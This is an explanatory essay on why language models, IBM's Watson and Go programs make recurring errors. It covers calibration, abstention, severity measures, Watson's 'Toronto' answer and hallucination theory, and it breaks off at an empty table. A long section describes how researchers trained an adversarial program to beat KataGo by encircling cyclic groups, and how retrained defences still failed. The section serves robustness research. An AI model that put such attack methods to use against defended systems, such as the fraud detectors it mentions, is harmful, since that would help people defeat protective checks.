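# Why language and game-playing AI makes characteristic errors, and whether scale and mass use reduce them

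## How probabilistic systems answer, and what counts as a characteristic error

Many well-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by weighing probabilities. They score each output they could give and choose one that scores well. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, scored candidate answers to each clue. The strongest programs for the board game Go score possible moves. A speech recogniser scores the word strings that a sound might represent, a translation program scores sentences in the target language, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT scores the pieces of text that might come next.

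These systems are right often enough to be useful, but when they go wrong they tend to do so in recognisable ways, sometimes where hardly any person would. Watson, for example, answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. A *characteristic error* is a kind of mistake that recurs because of how a system works, though its details can change each time. A chatbot that invents a birthday for a little-known person may give a date in March today and one in June tomorrow, and it will probably invent a date for the next little-known person too. A reply that breaks off because a server failed is a one-off slip that doesn't help predict the next mistake.

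In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) set out to catalogue the recurring failures of language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to identify each model's "failure signature". They point out that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from bad formatting, an arithmetic slip or a fault in the test itself. The best-known characteristic error of language models is *hallucination*, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement that a model generates.

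Public arguments about such errors tend to confuse three questions: why the errors arise, whether they diminish as the systems improve and more people use them, and how much serious error the public will accept from a technology that is mostly right. People who cite a silly mistake as proof that the method is hopeless are using evidence about why errors arise to answer whether they will diminish. Replying that next year's version will make fewer mistakes doesn't address how much serious error the public will accept.

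### Scoring the possible outputs and choosing one

Huyen (2024), a writer on machine learning, gives the simple example of an email filter with two possible outputs, spam and not spam. The filter computes a probability for each, say 90% and 10%. A language model does the same for a much longer list of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words but can usually be thought of as words.

Take the unfinished sentence "Anna keeps her bicycle in the". A model might give these probabilities (the numbers are invented) for the next word:

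| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| garage | 60% |
| shed | 20% |
| hall | 10% |
| basement | 6% |
| kitchen | 1% |
| all other words together | 3% |

In *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026), a class exercise from the University of Southern California, students type the opening of a sentence about education into a small language model and inspect its ten most likely next words, ranked by probability.

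A separate rule then picks a word from the list. The simplest rule, called greedy decoding, always takes the top entry, so the sentence always ends in "garage". Another rule, *sampling*, works like a weighted lottery in which "garage" comes up six times in ten, "shed" twice in ten and "kitchen" once in a hundred. Sampling is one reason a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Operators can adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, explains that low values favour the likelier outputs and high values give more varied ones. At the standard temperature of 1, "garage" is three times as likely as "shed". At 0.5 it is nine times as likely, and at 2 only about 1.7 times. Operators can also shorten the list before the draw. Raschka, another writer on machine learning, describes a method called top-k,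 in which the program keeps a fixed number of the likeliest candidates, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. If it keeps two, "garage" rises to 75% and "shed" to 25%.

After the program picks a word, it adds the word to the text, computes a new list for the next position, and repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

The percentages in the table describe how sentences like this one usually continue and contain no information about Anna. If she happens to keep her bicycle in the kitchen, the model will almost always produce a fluent sentence that is false, even though it is working normally. Lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent but no more accurate, since the model then gives the same wrong answer every time.

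In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute errors to the fitting of a model to a body of language, and they prove that such fitting leads to some false statements even when the text contains none. They disagree with the view, common among people who dismiss chatbots as "autocomplete", that the word-by-word procedure is to blame. A human speaker also produces one word at a time. And a rule for next words is mathematically equivalent to a rule for whole texts, because multiplying the probability of each word, given the words before it, yields the probability of the whole text.

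### How developers make a chatbot

The fitting happens in a first stage called pre-training. Developers run an enormous collection of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.5 if that probability was 60% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

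The product is a *base model*, which continues text in the style of its training text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a page of exam questions would. OpenAI notes that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the language as a whole from them.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example replies and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on people's ratings of replies or, for mathematics and computer code, on whether the answer is correct, which a program can check. Companies then add other software, such as filters and web search, before releasing the model to the public. A wrong answer can therefore come from the base model, from post-training or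 from a bad web page that the search tool fetched.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube and confidently explains why a white cube counts as dark. The reasoning model writes down several candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compares them with the clues and settles on the coffee bean. It still works by predicting the next word, but its notes become part of the text on which later words depend, so a better guess can replace an early bad one before the answer appears. The notes can also be irrelevant or repetitive. The amount a model writes is not a reliable measure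 of its capability either. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, says the model can solve problems in fewer written steps than its predecessor.

*Scale* means the size of a model (its number of weights), the amount of its training data and the computing power used to train it. The small model in the USC exercise has 1.1 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Kalai and colleagues use for some of their examples, has about 600 billion. For years developers improved their systems mostly by increasing all three quantities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the gains since the start of 2025 have come from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. A newer model is therefore not necessarily larger, and an error may disappear between versions for reasons other than scale.

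### Calibration and abstention

These systems run on probabilities, which can be judged by their *calibration*, the match between stated probability and actual frequency. The standard comes from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 statistics paper, Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) applies the same test to machine learning. It should rain on about 80% of the days for which a well-calibrated model predicts an 80% chance of rain.

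A calibrated system still makes mistakes. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about twenty should be wrong, and if only five were wrong, the system would be underconfident. Calibration is also not the same as knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be dry.

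A chatbot's confidence can be measured in two ways, and the results can differ. One measure is the probability that the model computes for its own output. The other is the confidence it reports when asked, which is itself generated text. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests reported confidence by requiring a whole number from 0 to 100 for each multiple-choice question, where 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Testers can then check whether about three-quarters of the answers given with a confidence of 75 are right.

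*Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of doubt and partial refusals, in which the model says it has no answer but then suggests one. The survey also includes refusals to avoid harm, such as when a chatbot will not explain how to make a poison, but only refusals due to lack of knowledge are relevant to the study of error.

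A weather forecaster can make fewer errors by abstaining, even if his skill stays the same. Suppose he must announce either "rain" or "dry" on each of 100 days, and his calibration is perfect. If he is 90% sure on 60 of the days and 60% sure on the other 40, he will be wrong on 6 of the first group and 16 of the second, 22 in all. If he stays silent on the 40 less certain days, he will give 60 forecasts and get 6 wrong. The public would lose 40 forecasts, 24 of which would have been correct, so whether abstaining is better depends on how much harm a wrong forecast does.

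### Error rate, error count, severity and detectability

When people disagree about whether AI errors are getting better or worse, they are often measuring different things.

The *error rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. OpenAI instead sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and takes each as a share of all the questions, so the two measures differ when a system abstains. The cautious forecaster was wrong on 6 days in 100, which gives him an error rate of 6% by OpenAI's method and 10% per answer given. Both figures are valid, but they should not be compared with each other.

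The *error count*, the total number of wrong answers that people receive, depends on use as much as on quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI at almost a billion. If a billion people each asked one question a day and 1% of the answers were wrong, there would be ten million wrong answers a day. If the error rate then halved while use tripled, the count would rise to fifteen million. A company can therefore truthfully report that its product has become twice as reliable in a year when more people than ever are getting bad answers from it.

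Neither figure captures *severity*, the amount of harm an error can do. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a proposal for measuring it, starts from the observation that a wrong publication date and an invented court opinion each add one to the tally, though their consequences differ enormously. The remedy it offers comes from the study of earthquakes:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm$$

Here $N$ is the number of errors of severity $m$ or worse, $a$ sets the total number of errors, and $b$ sets how quickly $N$ falls as severity rises. Suppose two chatbots each make 1,000 errors. If $b$ is 1 for the first, $N$ falls to a tenth with each step up the scale, so one error remains after three steps. If $b$ is 0.5 for the second, about 32 remain. If both gave the same number of answers, their error rates are equal, but most people would much rather rely on the first. The scheme depends on judges scoring severity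 consistently, which is harder than marking an answer right or wrong.

*Detectability* is how easily a user can spot the error. It depends on both the mistake and the reader. A resident sees at once that a chatbot has put the town's railway station on the wrong street, but a visitor may not notice until they arrive. Hallucinations are hard to detect because they are plausible by definition. An invented court opinion, for example, looks real until someone searches for the case. Readers also vary in how carefully they check, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. A grave error may do no damage if everyone notices it, but a modest one that goes unnoticed can be copied from one document to another.

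### Why the answer may differ by type of error

If AI's mistakes have different causes, there is no single answer to whether they will stop. OpenAI contrasts spelling with the birthdays of pets. Spelling follows regular patterns that appear throughout the training text, so a larger model trained on more text has more to learn from. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date was not in the training data, a model can only guess or abstain, however skilled it is with language. Kalai and colleagues add problems that are mathematically hard, such as decrypting a message without the key, which even a far more capable system could not solve.

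Other causes lie in what people put into the systems or ask of them. In a January 2026 guide for students, Duke University Libraries list four reasons why chatbots still make things up: tests that favour guessing, training text full of falsehoods and opinion, training that rewards agreeable replies, and the human habit of leaving much of what we mean unsaid. Different people would have to fix these. Those who write and publish the tests would have to improve them, and those who collect the text would have to clean it. A larger model trained on the same text with the same rewards could produce replies that are just as flattering.

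The public may also tolerate some types of error more than others. A pharmacist can correct a misspelt drug name, but a wrong dose in a well-written sentence may reach the patient. If it harms the patient, a falling error rate will do little to reassure the family.

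## How Watson and the Go programs failed while winning

Watson answered "Toronto" at the end of a game it was winning easily. In February 2011, IBM entered it in a televised two-game *Jeopardy!* match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the show's history. Before the last clue of the first game, Watson had $36,681, Rutter $5,400 and Jennings $2,400, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*.

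In the category "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, where O'Hare is named for a naval pilot and Midway for the 1942 battle. Watson responded "What is Toronto?????" Contestants must phrase their responses as questions, and the extra question marks indicated low confidence. Watson still won the match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

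Mike Moran, who used to work with Watson's builders, calls this sort of answer a "howler" in The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* (2019). Even a viewer who doesn't know the right city can tell that this one is wrong.

### From the clue to a confidence score

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and scoring them.

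Watson first parsed the clue, looking among other things for a word stating what kind of thing the answer is. In a clue about a chess manoeuvre from the 1500s that speeds up the game, that word is "maneuver", and the answer is castling. About 12% of clues have no such word, and many of these refer to the answer only by a pronoun. The airport clue, for example, refers to the city only as "its", and only the category title shows that the answer is an American city. The second half of the clue also omits the words "airport" and "is named", which a human reader supplies without noticing. A program that fails to supply them gets little help from the mention of a battle, which is a person's best pointer to Midway.

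Watson then searched its offline library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books and extracted several hundred candidate answers. IBM made this search broad because no later step could recover an answer that the search had missed. In tests, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions. For the airport clue, the list included the right answer, Chicago.

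Quick tests cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson then searched again for passages containing both the candidate and the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs assessed the results. Ferrucci's team describe a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, for which Watson found a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counts matching words scores Ford and Nixon about equally, while one that compares the grammar of the clue with that of the passage favours Nixon. Other scorers checked dates or geography. If a question asks for an Asian city, the geographical scorer supports Beijing and not Sydney. The same kind of check would have counted heavily against Toronto if Watson had firmly classified the question as one about US cities.

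A statistical model then combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence, an estimate of the chance that the candidate was correct. IBM had trained this model on old clues with known answers, so it gave more weight to types of evidence that had been reliable on those clues. Combining the scores could correct for a misleading one. For a clue about which country has the longest land border with Chile, simple search favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often covered a border dispute between the two countries. Argentina, the right answer, came out ahead because it scored higher on geography and on the quality of the supporting passages.

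On an ordinary clue, Watson compared its top confidence with a threshold before it pressed the buzzer. A correct response earns the value of the clue and a wrong one loses the same amount. For a confidence $p$ and a clue worth $V$, the expected gain from answering is

$$pV-(1-p)V=(2p-1)V$$

which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. That fits the cutoff of 50% reported in the online commentary *Watson, come here, I want you*, but the best threshold also depends on the state of the game. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, describe a player with just under half the leader's score when the last clue before the final round comes up. That player may have to buzz on a poor guess, because staying silent guarantees defeat.

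Watson's strength came in large part from its ability to skip clues. By 2010, it got about 85% of its answers right in tests where it answered only the 70% of clues on which it was most confident. An older IBM system, which the team had spent four weeks adapting to the show, was right only 47% of the time even on the 5% of clues on which it was most confident. In his record run of 74 wins in 2004, Jennings answered 62% of the clues on average and got 92% of those right.

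### Why "U.S. Cities" counted for so little

Category titles on *Jeopardy!* are often puns or loose themes. The clues under "tutu much", for example, are about ballet. Even a plain title can mislead. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained the Toronto error to the *New York Times* in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (Markoff, 2011). He said Watson's data contained many cases in which the title was "U.S. Cities" and the answers were countries, European cities or people. The title therefore had little effect on Watson's scores for possible answers. Ferrucci wrote in a post on the match that the words "U.S. city" would have counted for more in the clue itself, according to *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011).

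The researchers gave Moran a more specific explanation. They had at first used the category to exclude candidate answers, which would have made Watson reject Toronto and answer Chicago, but they switched that feature off because Watson got more answers right without it. Moran adds that Final Jeopardy categories are never jokes, so the team could have treated that round differently. His account is second-hand, and he misquotes the clue by swapping the hero and the battle, but he agrees with Ferrucci that the team had good statistical reasons to distrust category titles.

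Suppose that, in every thousand clues, a strict filter would correct 20 answers and spoil 30 (the numbers are invented). A team that wants the most correct answers will remove the filter. Some of the 20 errors that remain will look idiotic because they break a rule printed at the top of the board, and no one will notice the 30 errors avoided. Moran points out that developers can instead accept somewhat more mistakes to get fewer outlandish ones. IBM was building a system to win a quiz, where every wrong answer to a given clue carries the same penalty.

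Watson gave the category title little weight, which explains why Toronto stayed on the list but not why it came first. Ferrucci suggested that Watson may have found support in the existence of US towns called Toronto and in the Canadian city's baseball team, which plays in the American League. Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?* notes that one of those towns is in Illinois but is too small to have an airport. Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019) objects that, even so, O'Hare is not in Toronto and the Canadian city is not in the United States.

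Toronto is hard to defend as a reasonable answer, but it only had to score slightly better than Chicago, and Watson had found little support for either. Toronto's main airport is named after Lester Pearson, a Canadian prime minister who served in the First World War, so the evidence may have included a partial match with the first half of the clue. This explanation is a reconstruction. Good Morning America reported that, according to IBM, the mistake puzzled even Watson's developers.

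Watson made a related mistake earlier in the same game. In a category called "The Art of the Steal", a clue required an art period and Watson named an artist, although the right answer was lower on its list of candidate answers. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned in 2010 that deciding whether a candidate is the right type of thing was "a common source of critical errors". The Toronto answer therefore looks like a characteristic error, even though its details were unusual.

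### The forced guess and the small bet

Published accounts give different figures for Watson's confidence. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, gave 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago in an article that Mind Matters quotes. Rashid and Good Morning America both give about 30% for Toronto and attribute it to Ferrucci. Baker's figures are probably better, since he followed the project closely and reports both candidates to the nearest point. The higher figure might come from confusion with another guess in the same game, which Watson made with 32% confidence. Both figures for Toronto are well below Watson's usual threshold. By Baker's figures, Chicago was only three points behind, so giving the category a little more weight could have put it first.

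Watson bet and lost $947, the figure that Markoff and IEEE Spectrum report. Newser's *Jeopardy Supercomputer Slips Up but Still Wins Big on Day 2* gives the bet as $975, but it also gives Watson's score after the round as $35,734, which is $947 less than the $36,681 Watson had before.

Watson bet $947 before it received the clue, so the bet could not reflect its confidence in the answer "Toronto". Several journalists, and Ferrucci himself in Rashid's account, took the small bet as a sign that Watson recognised its own ignorance. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* quotes a *New Scientist* report that makes the same connection. But in Final Jeopardy, players see the category and write down their bets before they see the clue. Gerald Tesauro, who worked on the betting, explains the method in *Watson's wagering strategies* (2011). Watson estimated its chance of being right from the category title and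 its record on thousands of past categories, then chose the bet that gave it the best chance of winning the match after allowing for risk. The $947 may reflect a poor forecast for "U.S. Cities", a large lead or both.

Watson's confidence in its final-round answer was 14%, but guessing was still better than leaving the answer blank. The final round has no buzzer, and a blank response loses the bet just as a wrong one does. Guessing gave an average loss of about $682, compared with a certain loss of $947 for a blank. Most tests of language models reward guessing in much the same way. Baker writes that Watson would not have buzzed on a normal clue, and that the team considered programming it to admit ignorance in such cases but decided to let it guess. IBM had a group, known as the "dumb team", whose job was to prevent embarrassing answers.

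Even a well-calibrated system will usually be wrong when it guesses with 14% confidence. The 32% guess was also forced, because it came on a Daily Double, a clue that the player who selects it must answer alone. The clue concerned objects stolen from a museum in 2003. Watson said it was going to guess and gave the correct response, though few people remember it.

A human partner could have helped Watson correct the Toronto error. In *Watson*, Polkosky (2011) imagines the system offering Toronto in conversation, the host replying that Toronto is in Canada, and the system moving on to Chicago. She points out that the game allowed no such exchange. This kind of correction works only if the partner spots the mistake, which is easy with Toronto. If Watson had named a wrong American city, many people would not have noticed.

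### How a Go program decides who is winning

Watson assigned low confidence to its worst answer, but Go programs have lost games while their own estimates showed them comfortably ahead.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game has far too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo, from the Google-owned company DeepMind, dealt with this by combining neural networks with search.

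The networks supply two judgements about any position. One is a probability for each possible move, which indicates where a strong player would be likely to go next. The other is an estimate of who is winning. The search uses both to decide which continuations to explore. At each step it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of the continuations explored so far after move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the probability the network gave the move before the search. $N$ is the number of search steps spent on the position, $n(a)$ is the number spent on move $a$, and $c$ is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. After many steps, the program plays the move it has explored most.

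The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. With $c=1$ and a search of 10,000 steps, a move to which the network gave a probability of 10%, and which the search has tried 99 times, has a bonus of 0.1. A move with a probability of 0.01% that the search has never tried has a bonus of only 0.01. The search may therefore neglect an improbable move even when it is the best one.

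Search can also correct the network. If a move looks good but leads to a disaster five moves later, the search may reach the disaster and lower the move's score. But the search depends on the network's estimates of the positions where it stops. If the network misjudges all of those positions in the same way, extra search mostly repeats the mistake until it reaches positions where the loss is obvious.

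Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, exposed a failure of this kind in March 2016, after losing the first three games of a five-game match against AlphaGo. At move 78 of the fourth game, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo's network had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the match that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, but that the program still put its chance of winning at around 70% and its estimate collapsed only at about move 87. Lee won that game, and AlphaGo won the match by four games to one.

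### An attacker built to beat KataGo

One loss in five games to one of the best players in the world doesn't show how common such failures are. Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for them systematically in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They targeted KataGo, a free program that plays better than any human professional, by training a second program that was rewarded only for beating it. The second program played many games against KataGo, which stayed fixed throughout, and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

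The first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early. Go ends when both players pass, and at that point the formal rules used for computer play gave the attacker more points. Many Go players were unimpressed because human players would have agreed that KataGo had won. The researchers then added a safeguard against early passing and trained a new attacker.

This attack exploited a weakness that did not depend on the scoring rules. It led KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which Go players call a cyclic group, around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and the capture of so many stones decided the game. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any human, even though it was not good at Go in the ordinary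 sense. Without further training, it also won some games against other leading programs, which suggests that the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

The reason rings cause trouble is less certain. One conjecture is that the network estimates a chain's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the same information would come round again and the network would count it twice. A human beginner can trace the ring and see that it has no escape.

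People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play (Waters, *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*, *Financial Times*, February 2023). Pelrine distracted the program with moves elsewhere on the board while he completed the encirclement. He said a human opponent would have easily spotted the danger.

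### Attempts to repair the weakness

The obvious remedy is *adversarial training*, in which developers add successful attacks to a system's training so that it learns to resist them. KataGo's developers did this with positions containing cyclic groups. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One of these alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, over several rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different design, in case the old design caused the problem.

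Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the repaired program. Against one retrained version of KataGo, a new attacker won 65% of games when the program used 4,096 search steps for each move. Against a later version, an attacker won 56% even at 65,536 steps. Even with retraining and a great deal of search, KataGo still lost more than half its games to an opponent that wasn't good at Go in general. The two figures come from different versions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of extra search.

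Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic group. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise the rings in its new training examples without learning the general principle that a ring can die like any other chain. Human players grasp that principle once and apply it to rings of every shape. The repairs still helped somewhat, because old attacks stopped working and attackers had to work to find new ones. But defenders of Go programs have three advantages that most other systems lack entirely: the rules are fixed, each game has a clear winner, and developers can generate as many practice games as their computing resources allow.

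### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo can be far stronger than any human in ordinary games and still lose easily to a trained amateur who deliberately creates a dangerous ring. Suppose that such rings arise in one ordinary game in 10,000 (again an invented number). KataGo would then lose at most 0.01% of its ordinary games because of them, too few to affect its ranking. A tester who watched 1,000 ordinary games would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem, but an opponent who knows how to create a ring can do so in nearly every game.

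A program's average win rate therefore puts no upper limit on how often it loses to a deliberate attacker. Likewise, KataGo's 97% loss rate against an attacker is not evidence that it often makes mistakes when people use it to study their games.

The attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo is not a reliable forecast for ordinary competition, because the attacker trained against a fixed opponent and could look inside it, which no tournament player can do. But that access was only necessary for discovering the weakness. Pelrine exploited it from memory, and anyone who has studied the published games can try to do the same. People trying to get past a bank's fraud detector or an email filter have a strong motive to find and share such weaknesses, so the worst-case performance of these systems deserves its own test. For someone who uses a Go program to practice at home, average performance is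 a reasonable guide, because no opponent has that motive.

Calibration is also measured as an average, so a program's estimates of its winning chances could be accurate over a million normal games and badly wrong in the few thousand that an attacker has steered towards rings. A rule that made Watson stay silent below 50% confidence would have blocked the answer "Toronto", whether its confidence was 14% or 30%. The same rule would have allowed AlphaGo's reply to Lee, when its estimated chance of winning was about 70%, and would not have stopped KataGo from defending its ring too late.

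## Why a model fitted to text states some falsehoods

KataGo's rings rarely matter unless an opponent sets out to build one, but language models get plain questions wrong even when nobody designed them to trick the model. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

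A language model states some falsehoods because its training text contains false statements that it can repeat. It would still state some if the text were free of errors, because it learns how sentences usually continue, not which of them are true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often a certain kind of model invents facts even when its training text contains no errors. The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They expect real base models to do worse than the limit because real training text contains errors.

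### From writing statements to judging them

A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, and neither does one that recites a random document from an error-free training set. But neither model fits the language as a whole, which is the purpose of pre-training. So the proof has to show that a model that does fit the language well must produce some falsehoods.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing with a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, which is to label plausible statements as valid or false. Half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are picked at random from the plausible falsehoods, each with an equal chance. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ plausible falsehoods, a statement is labeled valid when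 the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and false otherwise.

The result is a lower limit on the model's errors when it writes:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items it mislabels. $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If a model mislabels 10% of the quiz items, there are 100 falsehoods for every valid statement, and $\delta$ is 0.01, then at least 18% of its own statements are false.

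The number 2 comes from the quiz's makeup and the labelling rule. Falsehoods make up only half the quiz, so each one has a chance of $1/(2|E|)$ of coming up as a quiz item. The model labels a falsehood as valid only if it gives that falsehood a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore writes any falsehood it labels as valid more than twice as often as the quiz presents it.

Labeling valid statements as false also leads a calibrated model to write falsehoods. Suppose 30% of real text consists of valid statements to which the model assigns a probability below the threshold. These statements make up 15% of the quiz, and the model gets all of them wrong. Because the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output must also consist of statements below the threshold. Valid statements can make up very little of that output, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at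 most $1/|E|$. The rest of the 30% must be false.

The formula is useful because the reasons programs mislabel things, which researchers have studied for decades, also explain errors in writing. A good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so the lower limit on its spelling errors is close to zero. For the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, no contestant can do better than chance. $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is then one half, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100% for a calibrated model that names a date.

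A badly designed model can also fail the quiz even when the data contain everything it needs. Kalai and colleagues use the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words beginning with "He", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". They prove that it will be wrong at least half the time if the two openings are equally common. More training text would not have helped, but a model that uses more of the preceding words can easily get it right. Miscounting the letters in a word is a modern error of the same kind. Better model design may remove such errors, but it can't supply a birthday that isn't in the data.

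The theory defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, explains that a fact in this framework is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Repeating a mistake from Wikipedia would not count as a hallucination.

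### Why ordinary training keeps miscalibration small

The limit constrains a model only if $\delta$ is small. The model gives some statements a probability above the threshold, and $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that these statements make up and the share of real text that they make up. The model that recites training documents avoids the limit because its $\delta$ is large. All its output consists of above-threshold statements. If a tenth of real text consists of statements missing from its training set, above-threshold statements make up only 90% of real text, and $\delta$ is 0.1.

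Training pushes $\delta$ towards zero because it penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the text that actually occurs. One simple adjustment to the model is to multiply the probability of every statement in the group by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. If 80% of the model's output falls in the group but only 70% of real text does, a factor slightly below 1 will lower the average penalty. At a factor of 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the penalty has exactly the size of $\delta$, here 0.1. So as long as $\delta$ isn't zero, training still has an easy improvement to make, and a large network is flexible enough to make it.

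A model can have a $\delta$ of zero and still be uninformative, like a forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning. There is some evidence that real base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that the version after reinforcement learning was less so. Kalai and Vempala reprint those results but caution that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which covers the facts a model produces when it writes freely.

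### Birthdays and Turing's estimate

The error estimate depends on how often a model meets a fact that was missing from its training text. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating this, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 50 species appear exactly once, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This is because if each sighting in turn is set aside and compared with the other 999, exactly 50 of them are of species that don't appear among the rest.

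The same count applied to training text gives the *singleton rate*, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. If six of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, two give a mayor's, and the other two each give a different private citizen's, the singleton rate is 2 in 10. The denominator is the number of examples, not the number of people.

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. About a fifth of the birthdays in any further text from the same source will then belong to people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A calibrated model has to state birthdays for these people about as often as the source does, so it makes up the dates.

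The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate $sr$:

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ sr-\frac{2}{|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

$N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term with $\sqrt N$ allows for bad luck in the sample. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration, the limit depends heavily on the amount of data:

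| Training examples ($N$) | Allowance for sampling | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
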